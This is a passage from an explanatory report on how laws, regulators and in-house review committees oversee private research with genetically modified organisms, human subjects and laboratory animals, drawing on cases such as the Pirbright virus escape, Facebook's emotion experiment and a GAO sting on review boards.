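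The act applies to facilities where genetic engineering takes place, and the German states enforce it. A company must notify the authority before starting work at the lowest of four safety levels. At the second level it must register and normally wait 45 days, and at the top two it needs a licence. Running a facility without a required licence is punishable by up to three years in prison.

The rules apply even to hobbyists, whom funding conditions and product rules would not normally cover. In 2017, after American sellers began offering gene-editing kits for home use, Germany's federal consumer protection office warned buyers that they could be fined up to €50,000 for using the kits outside an approved facility.

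### The escape at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright, in the south of England. The virus almost certainly came from a site there shared by the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, and Merial, a private vaccine manufacturer. A small company, Stabilitech, also worked in the institute's laboratories. The outbreak cost more than £100 million, according to early estimates.

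The contained-use rules did not apply to Merial's vaccine work, because the virus was not genetically modified. Possessing the virus instead required a licence from Defra, the department responsible for farming, under the Specified Animal Pathogens Order. The Pirbright case is therefore evidence about licensing in general, not about the contained-use directive.

The institute used the virus in small experiments, while Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 litres. Both disinfected their liquid waste with chemicals and sent it through old drains to a shared treatment plant. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, concluded that live virus had most likely survived Merial's disinfection and leaked from the drains, and that contractors' vehicles had then carried it to a farm. But genetic tests could not establish which laboratory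 the virus came from.

Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) says HSE also thought that live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, but found that the company had met its duty to treat the waste first. If so, Merial could meet that duty and still release live virus into a leaking pipe. Callaghan found it unclear who was responsible for the safety of the whole site.

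Defra's inspectors knew that live virus could enter the drains and treated the pipes as part of the containment system. But apparently nobody inspected the pipes regularly and thoroughly. For years, Defra, Merial and the institute had discussed replacing them but had not found the money. In 2004, Merial asked Defra for its views on a plan to replace part of the system, and an official replied that the specification was outside his competence.

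Defra had few people to license and inspect laboratories that held animal pathogens. It spent about £100,000 a year on this work, and one official inspected all the highest-risk laboratories. It also had a conflict of interest, since it paid for about 65 per cent of the institute's work at Pirbright and relied on the institute during outbreaks. Its inspectors could recommend that it revoke a licence or ask the local council to prosecute, but they had no milder sanction. When Defra became worried about the institute's safety, it kept renewing the licence for shorter periods.

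Product regulation did not fill the gap. Government inspectors visited Merial every two years to check that it made its vaccines properly, and managers told Callaghan that these manufacturing standards were the main influence on their procedures. But the standards were meant to keep live virus out of the vaccine, so a company could meet them and still let the virus into the drains.

A team led by HSE was on the site by 5 August, two days after tests confirmed the outbreak. It examined the laboratories' air filters and ordered a drain survey, which revealed the defects. Peacock (2007), in *Health and Safety Executive finds severe failings at the Pirbright laboratory*, reported that HSE also found failures in record-keeping, maintenance and monitoring. The survey needed no new science, so an inspector could have ordered one before the escape.

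In November Merial released live virus into the drains again, and Defra suspended its licence. Callaghan recommended that HSE take over inspection and enforcement from Defra. He argued that an independent regulator would at least have checked that the drains worked. He also wanted a single set of rules for human and animal pathogens. He praised the contained-use regulations because they let a laboratory depart from a standard safety measure if its risk assessment justified this and the regulator agreed.

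Callaghan's case for HSE is persuasive because HSE had more specialists, better training and a wider range of penalties. But he was comparing how the two regulators were set up, and HSE had not faced an expensive repair that nobody wanted to fund. HSE later prosecuted the institute, now called the Pirbright Institute, for breaching its pathogen licence, though no virus escaped that time. The institute reported the breaches itself, pleaded guilty and was fined £22,000.

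### Complaints of delay and the European Biotech Act

EuropaBio, the European biotechnology trade association, says that EU rules hold back useful products. In *Building beyond the Biotech Act to unlock microbial innovation* (2026), it complained that the EU had not approved any genetically modified microbial products outside healthcare. That complaint is mostly about a separate directive, 2001/18/EC, which governs the release and sale of modified organisms. But in *Unlocking the potential of genetically modified microbial products in Europe* (2026), EuropaBio also proposed replacing the rules on release and contained use with a single regulation, with simpler procedures for low-risk work.

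HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* says that much contained use is low-risk laboratory work in class 1, which needs no separate notification once the premises are registered. For higher classes, the longest formal wait is 90 days, although questions from the authority can extend it. A company developing a drug over ten years can probably wait that long, but a start-up with a few months' money left may not be able to.

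The European Commission partly accepts the industry's criticism. In a May 2026 paper, it listed slow and complex procedures, fragmentation and a shortage of capital among the causes of Europe's weakness in biotechnology, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026). It maintains that it can speed up procedures without lowering safety standards. In March one of its officials told worried members of the European Parliament that all modified microbes would still need risk assessment and authorisation, as Agence Europe's *Genetically modified micro-organisms will continue to be subject to risk assessment* reports.

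The Commission proposed the European Biotech Act in December 2025, together with a directive that would ease the rules on selling modified microbes. Neither proposal lists the contained-use directive among the laws it would amend, so the start-up's notifications and waiting periods would apparently stay the same. The main changes concern later stages, such as clinical trials. Companies that develop gene therapies could benefit from a new category for treatments whose modified organisms pose little or no risk, according to the campaign group Inf'OGM.

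Meunier (2026) reports in *The Council of the EU wants to speed up the release* that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the accompanying directive on 16 June 2026. The main act was at an earlier stage in late June, and full negotiations had not begun.

The Commission also plans a second act, covering biotechnology outside healthcare, which could give EuropaBio another chance to seek changes to the rules on contained use. EuropaBio would classify microbes partly by whether they contain functional foreign DNA. That test would be easy to apply, but changing a virus's own genes can also make it more dangerous, so regulators would still need to assess the hazard separately.

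## When do human-subjects rules bind a private company?

Federal human-subjects rules bind a private company in the United States if it takes federal money for the research or tests a drug or other medical product on people. The Common Rule covers research that the federal government conducts or funds. Separate FDA rules cover trials of medical products, regardless of who funds them. A company that experiments on people without federal funding, and isn't testing a medical product, usually falls outside both sets of rules.

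### The Common Rule

The Common Rule got its name in 1991, when 14 federal departments and agencies joined the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in adopting the same text, according to HHS. It applies to research on living people, including medical studies, surveys and psychology experiments. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve a study before it begins, and the researchers must normally get each subject's informed consent.

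An institution that wants federal money for research on human subjects must first promise in writing to follow the rules that protect them. HHS's *Assurance Process* describes the standard form of this promise, the Federalwide Assurance. If the institution breaks the promise, the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* allows the funding agency to suspend or end support for the project and to count the breach against the institution's later applications.

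This funding condition covers only the funded research, whereas under the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA one grant binds the whole institution. A grant for one psychology study leaves the other studies on campus outside the Common Rule, though many universities apply the rule to all their research as a matter of policy. A company that takes no federal money has not promised to follow the rule. In 2001 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel that advised the president, warned that an unknown amount of research without federal funding was "completely unregulated under the federal system" (quoted in Maryland Attorney General 2002).

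### Permission to test a drug

Until the early 1960s, an American company could test a new drug on people without telling the FDA. Richardson-Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed it on to about 20,000 patients, while the FDA was still reviewing the company's application to sell it. The drug caused severe birth defects. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and companies have since had to notify the FDA before first testing a drug on people.

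To test an unapproved drug on people, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* requires the company to submit its plan for the trial, the results of its animal tests and details of how it makes the drug. The trial can begin after 30 days if the FDA does not object. In the EU, low-risk (class 2) work with modified microbes can also begin if the regulator does not object within a set period. The company also needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) and the subjects' consent.

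If the FDA objects, it orders a clinical hold, which can delay a new trial or suspend one already under way. An official can impose it by telephone. The company must stop recruiting, and patients already in the trial must come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk to the subjects, unqualified researchers and too little information to judge the danger. In the later phases, which test whether a drug works, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to show whether it does.

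When the FDA wrote these procedures in 1987, some commenters wanted most holds to take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied that its reviewers had little time to decide, according to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations, Part 3*. The final rules favour the agency. It must answer within 30 days after a company has dealt with every objection, but the company cannot resume even if the agency misses that deadline.

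Holds are fairly common. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser reported in the *Journal of Investigative Medicine* in 2016 that the FDA had put on hold 125, or about 9 per cent, of 1,410 applications it received in 2013. That figure leaves out trials that companies redesigned or dropped because they expected an objection.

### Inspection and refused data

Once a trial is running, the company has seven days to report any unexpected reaction to the drug that kills a subject or threatens their life. FDA inspectors can read and copy the records of the company and of the doctors who run the trial. The inspectors compare what a doctor reported with the patients' files, usually without learning the patients' names. A contractor that runs the trial for the company takes on the same duties.

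Inspectors visit only a small share of trial sites. In 2022 Maryanne Demasi reported in the *BMJ* that the FDA had inspected nine of the 153 sites in Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial before it licensed the vaccine, and 10 of the 99 in Moderna's. These trials were among the most closely watched, so a doctor in an ordinary trial has even less reason to expect a visit.

However, if the FDA finds that an investigator has repeatedly or deliberately broken the rules or submitted false information, it can disqualify them from receiving experimental drugs. Once disqualified, they also can't run any trial that supports an application for a product the agency regulates, including medical devices and food additives.

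Disqualifying an investigator can also harm the company. The FDA examines every application that contains the investigator's data and excludes whatever is unreliable. If the remaining evidence does not show that a trial is reasonably safe, the FDA can stop it. If the remaining evidence no longer justifies a drug's approval, the agency withdraws the drug from sale. The company must still submit the excluded results, so it cannot use the disqualification to hide unfavorable findings about its drug.

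Refusing data also lets the FDA influence trials abroad, which it cannot order stopped. A company can run a foreign trial without an IND, but the FDA will accept the results in support of an American application only if the trial followed good clinical practice, which includes review by an independent ethics committee and consent from the subjects. The FDA must also be able to check the data with an on-site inspection. It will still look at the results of a trial that fails these tests, but not as support for the application.

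### Why drug companies comply

A large trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and its results are worth little to a drug company if the FDA will not accept them. The company therefore has its own reason to keep good records and dismiss careless investigators, even at sites no inspector will visit.

Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that drug companies deal with the FDA repeatedly. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on the agency's future decisions and wants to stay on good terms with it. Carpenter also argues that companies run more experiments because the FDA demands more evidence than they would need to convince themselves.

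These incentives only affect people and companies that want to sell a drug in the United States. The legal duty to file an IND is broader and applies to anyone who experiments on people with an unapproved drug. But if they don't plan to apply for approval, the FDA has no application to refuse, so to enforce the duty it must find out about the experiment and go to court.

### One experiment, four organisations

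Suppose researchers want to know whether gloomy news lowers people's mood. For a week, a news app secretly shows half its users fewer cheerful stories, and the researchers measure the tone of what those users write.

A university with a federal grant for the study needs an IRB's approval. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree to take part, but not secret ones. The board could still waive consent if the study posed minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and did not harm the users' rights or welfare. It might also require the researchers to tell the users afterwards.

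A company that receives no federal funding can run the same experiment without a committee's approval. It must obey privacy and consumer protection laws, but these generally don't require prior review.

The FDA's rules depend on what the subjects receive, not on the company's business, so they don't bind a drug maker that only changes the news its users see. If the company also gives some users an experimental antidepressant, it needs an investigational new drug application (IND), approval from an institutional review board (IRB) and the users' consent. It might not need the IND if the antidepressant is already on the market, as long as the study doesn't significantly increase the drug's risks and the company doesn't plan to use the results to change the drug's label or advertising. It would still need the IRB's approval and the users' consent.

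A company in Maryland that does research on people has to follow the Common Rule even if it has no grant and does not give anyone a drug. It has nearly the same obligations as the university and could use the same exemptions and waivers.

### Maryland's law

Maryland passed this law in 2002 after a scandal over research on lead paint. The Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore had studied cheaper ways of reducing lead in rented homes where young children lived. Capital News Service's *Child Research Not Threatened by Court Ruling, Groups Assure Maryland Legislature* (2001) reports that parents sued, alleging that researchers had not warned them about lead exposure or properly explained the study's risks. Jack Schwartz, an assistant attorney general, advised legislators to consider extending the rules to research groups with no federal ties. The lead study already had federal funding and an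 IRB's approval, so the gap that the new law closed had not caused the scandal.

Maryland law requires anyone doing research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even if the research has no federal connection. The federal exemptions still apply. In a 2002 letter, the state's Attorney General wrote that an institution needs a reasonable process for deciding which studies are exempt, and quoted federal advice that researchers should not decide this for themselves.

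An IRB must also show the minutes of its meetings to anyone who asks, after removing confidential material. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research. But Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025) reproduces a provision that bars the state from suing if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted. It is unclear whether this bar would apply if the agency turned down the case because it had no authority over the company.

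The law did not create an inspection agency. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Human Subject Research* (2002) projected no direct effect on the state's finances, which suggests that nobody planned to hire inspectors. Maryland can therefore stop a private experiment that it hears about, but it is unlikely to hear about one that a company does not disclose.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

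Facebook ran an experiment much like the one above in January 2012. For a week, it reduced the number of positive or negative posts that some users saw from their friends. None of the 689,003 people in the study knew about it. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, a difference of about one emotional word in a thousand.

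The authors wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, but the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its IRB did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data and the academics had seen only the results. The journal published an expression of concern about consent but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

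The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Facebook had deceived its users. Two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, urged the state's attorney general to apply the 2002 law. According to the Maryland Attorney General's summary, that law covers research "conducted in Maryland". Facebook could have argued that its experiment took place in California, even if some of the users were in Maryland. The attorney general apparently took no action, so no court decided whether the law applied.

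Facebook does not seem to have been penalized for the experiment. In October 2014 it announced stricter internal review for research on sensitive subjects. The public learned of the experiment only because Facebook published it, and a company could avoid a similar scandal by not publishing its results.

### The herpes vaccine trial in St Kitts

William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, tested a herpes vaccine on 20 people in 2016, most of them Americans. The vaccine contained a live, weakened virus. Rational Vaccines, a company Halford had co-founded, ran the trial on the Caribbean island of St Kitts without an IND or an IRB's approval. The island's government later said that nobody had told it about the trial.

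American law may still have applied to the trial even though it took place abroad. A company that exports an unapproved drug to a country like St Kitts for a trial normally needs either an IND or a written certification to the FDA that the trial will follow good clinical practice. If Halford took the vaccine from Illinois without either, he probably broke the export rules. However, the FDA can enforce those rules only when it knows about a shipment.

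Halford died in June 2017, two months before Kaiser Health News exposed the trial. The news service later reported that he had also injected people with the vaccine in hotel rooms in Illinois in 2013. The FDA clearly had authority over those injections but did not stop them.

HHS asked the university for an explanation. The university first denied responsibility for a private company's trial, then investigated and admitted serious violations of federal rules and its own policies. Three participants sued Rational Vaccines in 2018, alleging that the vaccine had harmed them, and Kaiser Health News reported that the FDA had opened a criminal investigation. The investigation does not appear to have led to charges.

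No ethics committee had reviewed the St Kitts trial, so Rational Vaccines could not use its results to support an application to sell the vaccine in the United States and would need new trials. The results may still have had some commercial value, since investors including Peter Thiel put about $7 million into the company in 2017, after the trial ended.

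## What can animal research inspectors see and stop in a private laboratory?

Federal inspectors can see the animals, buildings and records in a private laboratory, but they cannot stop an experiment just because they think it is not worth doing. They work for APHIS, the branch of the Department of Agriculture that also helps run the select agent programme, and they enforce the Animal Welfare Act of 1966. Unlike the Common Rule, the Act applies even to companies that take no federal money, so such a company needs a committee's approval to experiment on a rabbit.

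### Who must register, and for which animals

The U.S. Code defines a research facility as any organisation or person that experiments on live animals and either receives federal money for the research or buys or transports the animals in commerce. A company that experiments on animals ordered from a commercial breeder will normally meet this definition.

The Act covers dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and lets the department add other warm-blooded animals. It does not cover fish or reptiles, or birds, rats and mice bred for research. Larry Carbone, a laboratory veterinarian, estimated in 2021 that rats and mice made up more than 99 per cent of the mammals in American laboratories, though others thought his estimate of their total number was far too high. A company that works only with mice bred for research does not have to register, however painful its experiments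 are.

The Act excludes rats, mice and birds for reasons more political than scientific. When Congress extended the Act to other warm-blooded animals in 1970, it left the choice of species to the department, which excluded these three groups. Animal welfare groups sued, and in 2000 the department agreed to consider covering them. Research organisations objected, and in 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act. Paulus-Jagric (2005), in *Laboratory Animals*, traces the dispute through all three branches of government over nearly forty years. Cost was clearly a concern, since the 2002 law also ordered a study of laboratories' compliance costs and of how much more money APHIS would need to keep up its other inspections.

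### Registration and the annual report

A dog breeder must pass an inspection before getting a licence, but a laboratory only has to register. It can ask for an inspection before it registers but does not need one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025). APHIS explains that a laboratory whose registration has lapsed sends in a form at least 10 days before it resumes work and pays no fee. Laboratories used to update their registration every three years, but APHIS dropped this requirement in *AWA Research Facility Registration Updates, Reviews, and Reports* (Federal Register, 2021) because it already collected the information in other ways.

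Each laboratory's annual report counts its animals by species and by how much pain the work caused. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a laboratory that withheld painkillers because they would have affected the results must describe the procedure and give its reasons. The National Anti-Vivisection Society, which campaigns against animal experiments, reports that 56,601 animals were in this category in 2024 and that the number fell in 2025. The society also found that the company Charles River Laboratories, in Massachusetts, reported 43,346 animals in 2025, more than any other facility.

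Counts of laboratories differ slightly. *First Look* (2026), by Rise for Animals, another campaign group, found annual reports from 995 facilities for 2025. The CM Law Library Blog's *U.S. APHIS Inspector Shortage Threatens Animal Welfare Act Oversight* cites about 900. Laboratories are a small part of what APHIS supervises. In 2025 it oversaw close to 16,500 licensees and registrants, including breeders and zoos, according to the American Kennel Club's *Current Animal Welfare Act* (2026).

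### The company's own committee

The laboratory's institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC), not APHIS, approves experiments, an example of delegated review. The chief executive appoints the committee's members, who must include a veterinarian and someone with no other connection to the company. The eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* requires each proposal to explain why the work needs animals and why it needs that species and number. The researcher must also have considered less painful alternatives.

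The company's managers cannot overrule the committee's refusal to approve a project. The committee can also suspend work that departs from the approved plan. It inspects the laboratory every six months, and if the company misses its own deadline for correcting a serious problem, the committee must tell APHIS within 15 business days. APHIS therefore depends on people chosen by the company it regulates, and how reliably they do the job is disputed.

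### Why inspectors cannot judge the research

The Act (7 U.S.C. § 2143(a)(6)) bars the department from making rules about the "design, outlines, or guidelines of actual research", apart from requiring laboratories to show that they meet professional standards of animal care. It also forbids inspectors to interrupt an experiment during a visit.

Until 1985 the clause protected the way a laboratory carried out an experiment as strongly as it protected the experiment's design. Congress then let the department set rules for pain relief and for care before and after surgery, but kept the bar on regulating design. Under these rules, a laboratory may still withhold painkillers for as long as is scientifically necessary for the experiment.

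The resulting compromise lets the state inspect the conditions of research but not decide what to study or how to design the study. Suppose a company tests new eye drops on 40 rabbits. An inspector can cite it for dirty cages, for failing to give a painkiller that the committee required, or for a proposal that never explains why it needs 40 rabbits. But the inspector cannot decide that 20 would be enough or that new eye drops are unnecessary.

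This arrangement makes practical sense because a veterinarian can recognise an infected wound in any laboratory, but would need to know a great deal about each field to judge whether an experiment was well designed. But much of the suffering comes from the experiment itself, and inspections do not assess whether the research is scientifically valid or ethically justified (NAVS, 2025). A laboratory can therefore have a perfect inspection record while doing painful work of no value, if its committee allows it.

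### From inspection to penalty

APHIS must inspect each laboratory at least once a year and keep returning until the laboratory has corrected any faults. The U.S. Code gives inspectors access to the premises, animals and required records "at all reasonable times", within the limits of constitutional search law. Most visits are unannounced. In the 2024 financial year, inspectors made more than 1,200 unannounced visits to research facilities, or slightly more than one per laboratory.

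If inspectors find a breach, they record a citation in a report that APHIS publishes online. There appears to be no official total of citations at laboratories alone. Some citations concern problems that the laboratory has already reported. UW–Madison's *February 4, 2025* (2025), for example, describes three citations for incidents that university staff had discovered, reported and acted on before the inspectors arrived.

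For more serious or repeated breaches, APHIS can send an official warning, negotiate a settlement or start a formal case. For the 2024 financial year, the Congressional Research Service counted 134 warnings, 39 settlements worth $461,675 and 19 orders that imposed $606,583 in fines. APHIS also suspended or revoked 16 licences. These figures cover everyone regulated under the Act, so laboratories account for only some of them.

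APHIS has fewer powers over laboratories than over breeders. The table compares its powers over each, based on the inspection rules and the penalties in section 2149 of the U.S. Code.

| Power | Licensed breeder | Registered laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect before work starts | Always | Only if the laboratory asks |
| Seize a suffering animal | Yes, if a breach caused the suffering | Only if the research no longer needs the animal |
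| Fine | Up to $10,000 per violation per day, before inflation | The same |
| Order it to stop a violation | Yes | Yes |
| Suspend or revoke a licence | Yes | No licence to suspend |
| Prosecute under the Act's general criminal penalty | Yes, with up to a year in prison | No |

If a laboratory fails to correct a breach after a warning, any federal agency that funds the research must also withdraw its support.

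### Audits and partial inspections

The Department of Agriculture's inspector general has criticised APHIS for decades. A 2014 audit covering laboratories found that APHIS had set penalties an average of 86 per cent below the legal maximum. More recent audits have concentrated on dog breeders. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections* (2025) found that APHIS had inspected 95 per cent of the breeders reviewed less often than the agency's own risk system required. In 57 per cent of routine inspections, inspectors had missed at least one area they should have checked, according to News From The States' *USDA inspections of dog breeders are often late and incomplete*. These figures do not measure how well APHIS inspects laboratories, but the agency inspects both with the same shortage of staff. It had 130 inspectors and supervisors in the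 2024 financial year and 115 by March 2025.

In February 2019, APHIS also began making only partial inspections of laboratories accredited by AAALAC International, a private non-profit body that laboratories join voluntarily. It did not announce the change. The Scientist's *USDA Only Carries Out Partial Inspections of Some Animal Labs* reports that researchers at Harvard's Animal Law & Policy Clinic discovered it through a public records request.

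Two animal protection groups sued in 2022, arguing that partial inspections did not satisfy the duty to inspect every laboratory each year. The department replied that it carried out "focused" inspections of accredited laboratories. A court dismissed the case, and the groups were appealing in May 2025.

Accredited laboratories have received a disproportionate share of severe citations, according to Vet Candy's *USDA Faces ‘Impossible’ Task in Overseeing Lab Animal Welfare Amid Shrinking Workforce*. This may partly be because they tend to be large, with more animals and more chances for something to go wrong. Even so, accreditation is a poor reason for APHIS to inspect less of what these laboratories do. Doing so to spend more time on other laboratories would make sense if accredited ones were safer for animals.

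### Fines after SEC v. Jarkesy

In June 2024 the Supreme Court cast doubt on the Department of Agriculture's power to fine anyone under the Act. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud through in-house proceedings. The Court held that he had a right to a jury trial, which an agency cannot provide. The department also imposes fines through in-house hearings, and a company can challenge them only in an appeals court, which has no jury. *Supreme Court Guts USDA's Power to Assess Civil Penalties* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris, concluded that the ruling undercut those fines too.

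That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The Court left an exception for cases about "public rights", such as immigration and public lands. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* notes that the Court has never fully defined these rights. The department could argue that they include animal welfare, but it might lose.

APHIS seems to have become much more cautious. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, counted 63 fines between April 2023 and June 2024 and only five from then until its later report, according to Courthouse News. Warnings rose from 66 to 91 per cent of all enforcement actions. APHIS was also losing inspectors; the institute put the drop at 15 per cent in 2025 alone, according to Legal Reader. A shortage of inspectors could explain why APHIS took fewer cases, but the higher share of warnings is harder to explain that way and is probably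 due to the ruling.

*Jarkesy* concerned fines, so the department can presumably still order a laboratory to stop a violation. But the Act's penalty for ignoring such an order is itself a fine. Congress has been considering the Better CARE for Animals Act, which would let the Justice Department seek penalties in federal court, where a company could have a jury trial.

### The Envigo case

Envigo ran a site in Cumberland County, Virginia, that bred beagles for laboratories. The company was licensed as a dealer, so its case shows what the government can do to a breeder rather than a laboratory. Inspectors cited the site for 74 violations, including inadequate veterinary care and insufficient food, according to The Farmville Herald's *Envigo agrees to plea deal in Cumberland beagles case*. Todd Kim, the assistant attorney general whose division prosecuted the company, later described overcrowded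 kennels, nursing mothers without food and dogs killed without proper sedation. APHIS could have suspended the licence but did not.

In May 2022 federal agents searched Envigo's site and seized the dogs in the worst condition, and the Justice Department sued the company. Within two months Envigo agreed to surrender the rest. The government removed more than 4,000 beagles in all, and the site closed.

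The criminal case took longer. In June 2024, one Envigo company pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Animal Welfare Act and another to conspiring to violate the Clean Water Act. The Justice Department's *Animal Breeder Pleads Guilty to Animal Welfare and Pollution Crimes* announced that their parent company, Inotiv, would guarantee more than $35 million in payments and accept an outside compliance monitor. The court later imposed a $22 million fine, half of it for the animal welfare offence, the Justice Department reported. Inotiv also had to spend $7 million to improve its facilities, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Company that bred beagles for research pleads guilty to neglect* (2024).

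The $11 million animal welfare fine was about ten times what APHIS obtained in the 2024 financial year in settlements and fines from everyone it regulated. The seizure helped the dogs more than the fine did, because it ended conditions that 74 citations had recorded but not stopped. But pollution law contributed a good deal to the outcome. The journalist Sarah Lynch reported that the animal welfare charge was a misdemeanour and the water charge a felony.

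Prosecutors could not easily repeat this against a laboratory. The Act's general criminal penalty does not cover research facilities, and inspectors cannot confiscate an animal that the laboratory still needs for an experiment. State cruelty laws may sometimes apply instead, but many of them exempt research.

### Ridglan Farms and the 2026 enforcement drive

State officials identified far more violations than federal inspectors at Ridglan Farms, a Wisconsin company that bred beagles and also did research. CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life* found that federal inspectors had cited Ridglan six times in a decade, twice at the research facility, and had classified none of the violations as critical. Wisconsin's agriculture department identified 494 violations of state rules between 2024 and 2025. The gap is very large, although the two agencies were applying different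 laws and may have counted violations differently.

In January 2025 a judge found probable cause to believe that Ridglan had committed crimes under the state's cruelty laws. The company denied breaking any law but agreed to give up its state licence to sell dogs to avoid prosecution. Rescue groups negotiated the release of more than 2,000 dogs in 2026.

The federal government has since promised to enforce the Animal Welfare Act more firmly. On 18 February 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi told the Justice Department to prioritize animal welfare cases and set up a team for searches and seizures. Mondaq's *Department Of Justice Elevates Animal Welfare Enforcement* warns companies that test on animals to expect closer attention, although most of the announcements were about dog fighting and illegal breeders. The measures the Department of Agriculture announced in September also dealt with companion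 animals, according to Coppernoll's *USDA announces a suite of new measures* (2026). Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Ordered To Prioritize Animal Welfare Enforcement* notes that the February initiative created no new legal duties. The initiative also could not extend the Act's criminal penalty to laboratories, because only Congress can do that.

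## How well do in-house committees work as gatekeepers?

In-house committees stop some bad research, but their verdicts are inconsistent and nobody has measured how much harm they prevent. In the United States, the institution that wants to do an experiment usually appoints the committee that reviews it and pays the committee's costs. Drug companies increasingly hire outside review boards instead. The three kinds of committee differ in several ways:

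| | IRB (human subjects) | IBC (recombinant DNA) | IACUC (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The research institution, or an independent review firm | The research institution | The institution's chief executive |
| Who pays | The institution, or the study's sponsor through fees | Usually the institution | The institution |
| Members from outside | At least one | At least two | At least one |
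| Power to refuse | Yes, and managers cannot overrule it | Yes, for experiments that need its approval | Yes, and managers cannot overrule it |
| What the regulator sees | Registration details, and records if it inspects | Membership lists and reports of problems | Annual reports, plus records and animals at inspections |

Some procedural rules make approval easier than refusal. An IRB can vote without its outside member present. An animal committee can let one member approve a proposal alone, but Johnson, Brown and Hickman explain in *Is ‘duplicative’ really duplication?* that only the full committee can withhold approval.

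### Why governments delegate

Regulators have too few staff to review every experiment themselves. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule, has about 21 employees, and only three or four work on compliance. More than 1,600 American organisations run IRBs under its oversight. Delegating review to in-house committees also moves most of its cost from the government to the institutions.

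Committees can also draw on expertise that a regulator would struggle to hire. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the biosafety committee at Virginia Tech, described the work in Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). He assigned proposals of 50 to 100 pages to members who knew the field, and if nobody on campus did, he found a reviewer at another university.

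Local knowledge matters because the same experiment can be safe in one laboratory and dangerous in another. Adelman's committee considered the researcher's experience, the staff's training and the laboratory itself. At a Columbia University meeting that a reporter attended, an outside member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS viruses could keep them apart.

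### Different committees, different verdicts

*Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) tested whether two animal research committees would agree about the same proposal. Plous and Herzog gave each of 150 proposals, already reviewed by one committee, to a committee at another institution. The design described on Grantome, a database of research grants, called for 50 committees with about 500 members in total.

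The two sets of verdicts were statistically unrelated. When one committee turned a proposal down, the other usually approved it. Reviewers also judged 61 per cent of the proposals hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

The second committees tended to be harsher, but this did not fully explain the disagreement, according to a journal note printed with the *Report of the UK Animal Procedures Committee for 2000*. Local knowledge might explain some of the rest, because a committee reviewing a stranger's proposal cannot easily tell how competent the laboratory is. Even so, researchers have good reason to doubt a verdict that depends on which committee reads the proposal. The study could not show which committee was right, or whether the stricter ones spared animals any pain.

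### The fake medical device

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes an undercover test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Its investigators invented a company with a mailbox for an address and a device meant to help women heal after surgery, and forged a medical licence for the researcher. They then sent the proposal to three independent IRBs, which they chose because these required less initial paperwork than others.

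Two of the boards asked for so much more information, including the results of the supposed animal tests, that the investigators gave up. A member of one of these boards called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But Coast IRB, a Colorado company, approved the proposal unanimously after asking for a simpler consent form. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Coast believed a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, which it could have checked in the agency's public database.

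According to BioWorld, Coast complained that the GAO had used fraud to trap it, and said that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. The other two boards received the same false papers and still noticed that the evidence of safety was missing, although boards normally deal with real companies and none of the three questioned the forged licence. Coast announced within weeks that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

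The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. The board could have approved the new site without registering with any federal agency, because neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules covered the trial.

The investigators registered the board with HHS anyway. They then used it to get HHS to approve their fake company's Federalwide Assurance, its promise to follow the Common Rule. HHS officials said that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month, and that the department did not check whether the information in them was true.

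The GAO's test shows that a company could get a dangerous study approved by choosing a lenient board. The GAO tested only three boards and did not choose them at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how often bad proposals get through.

### Can a company choose a lenient board?

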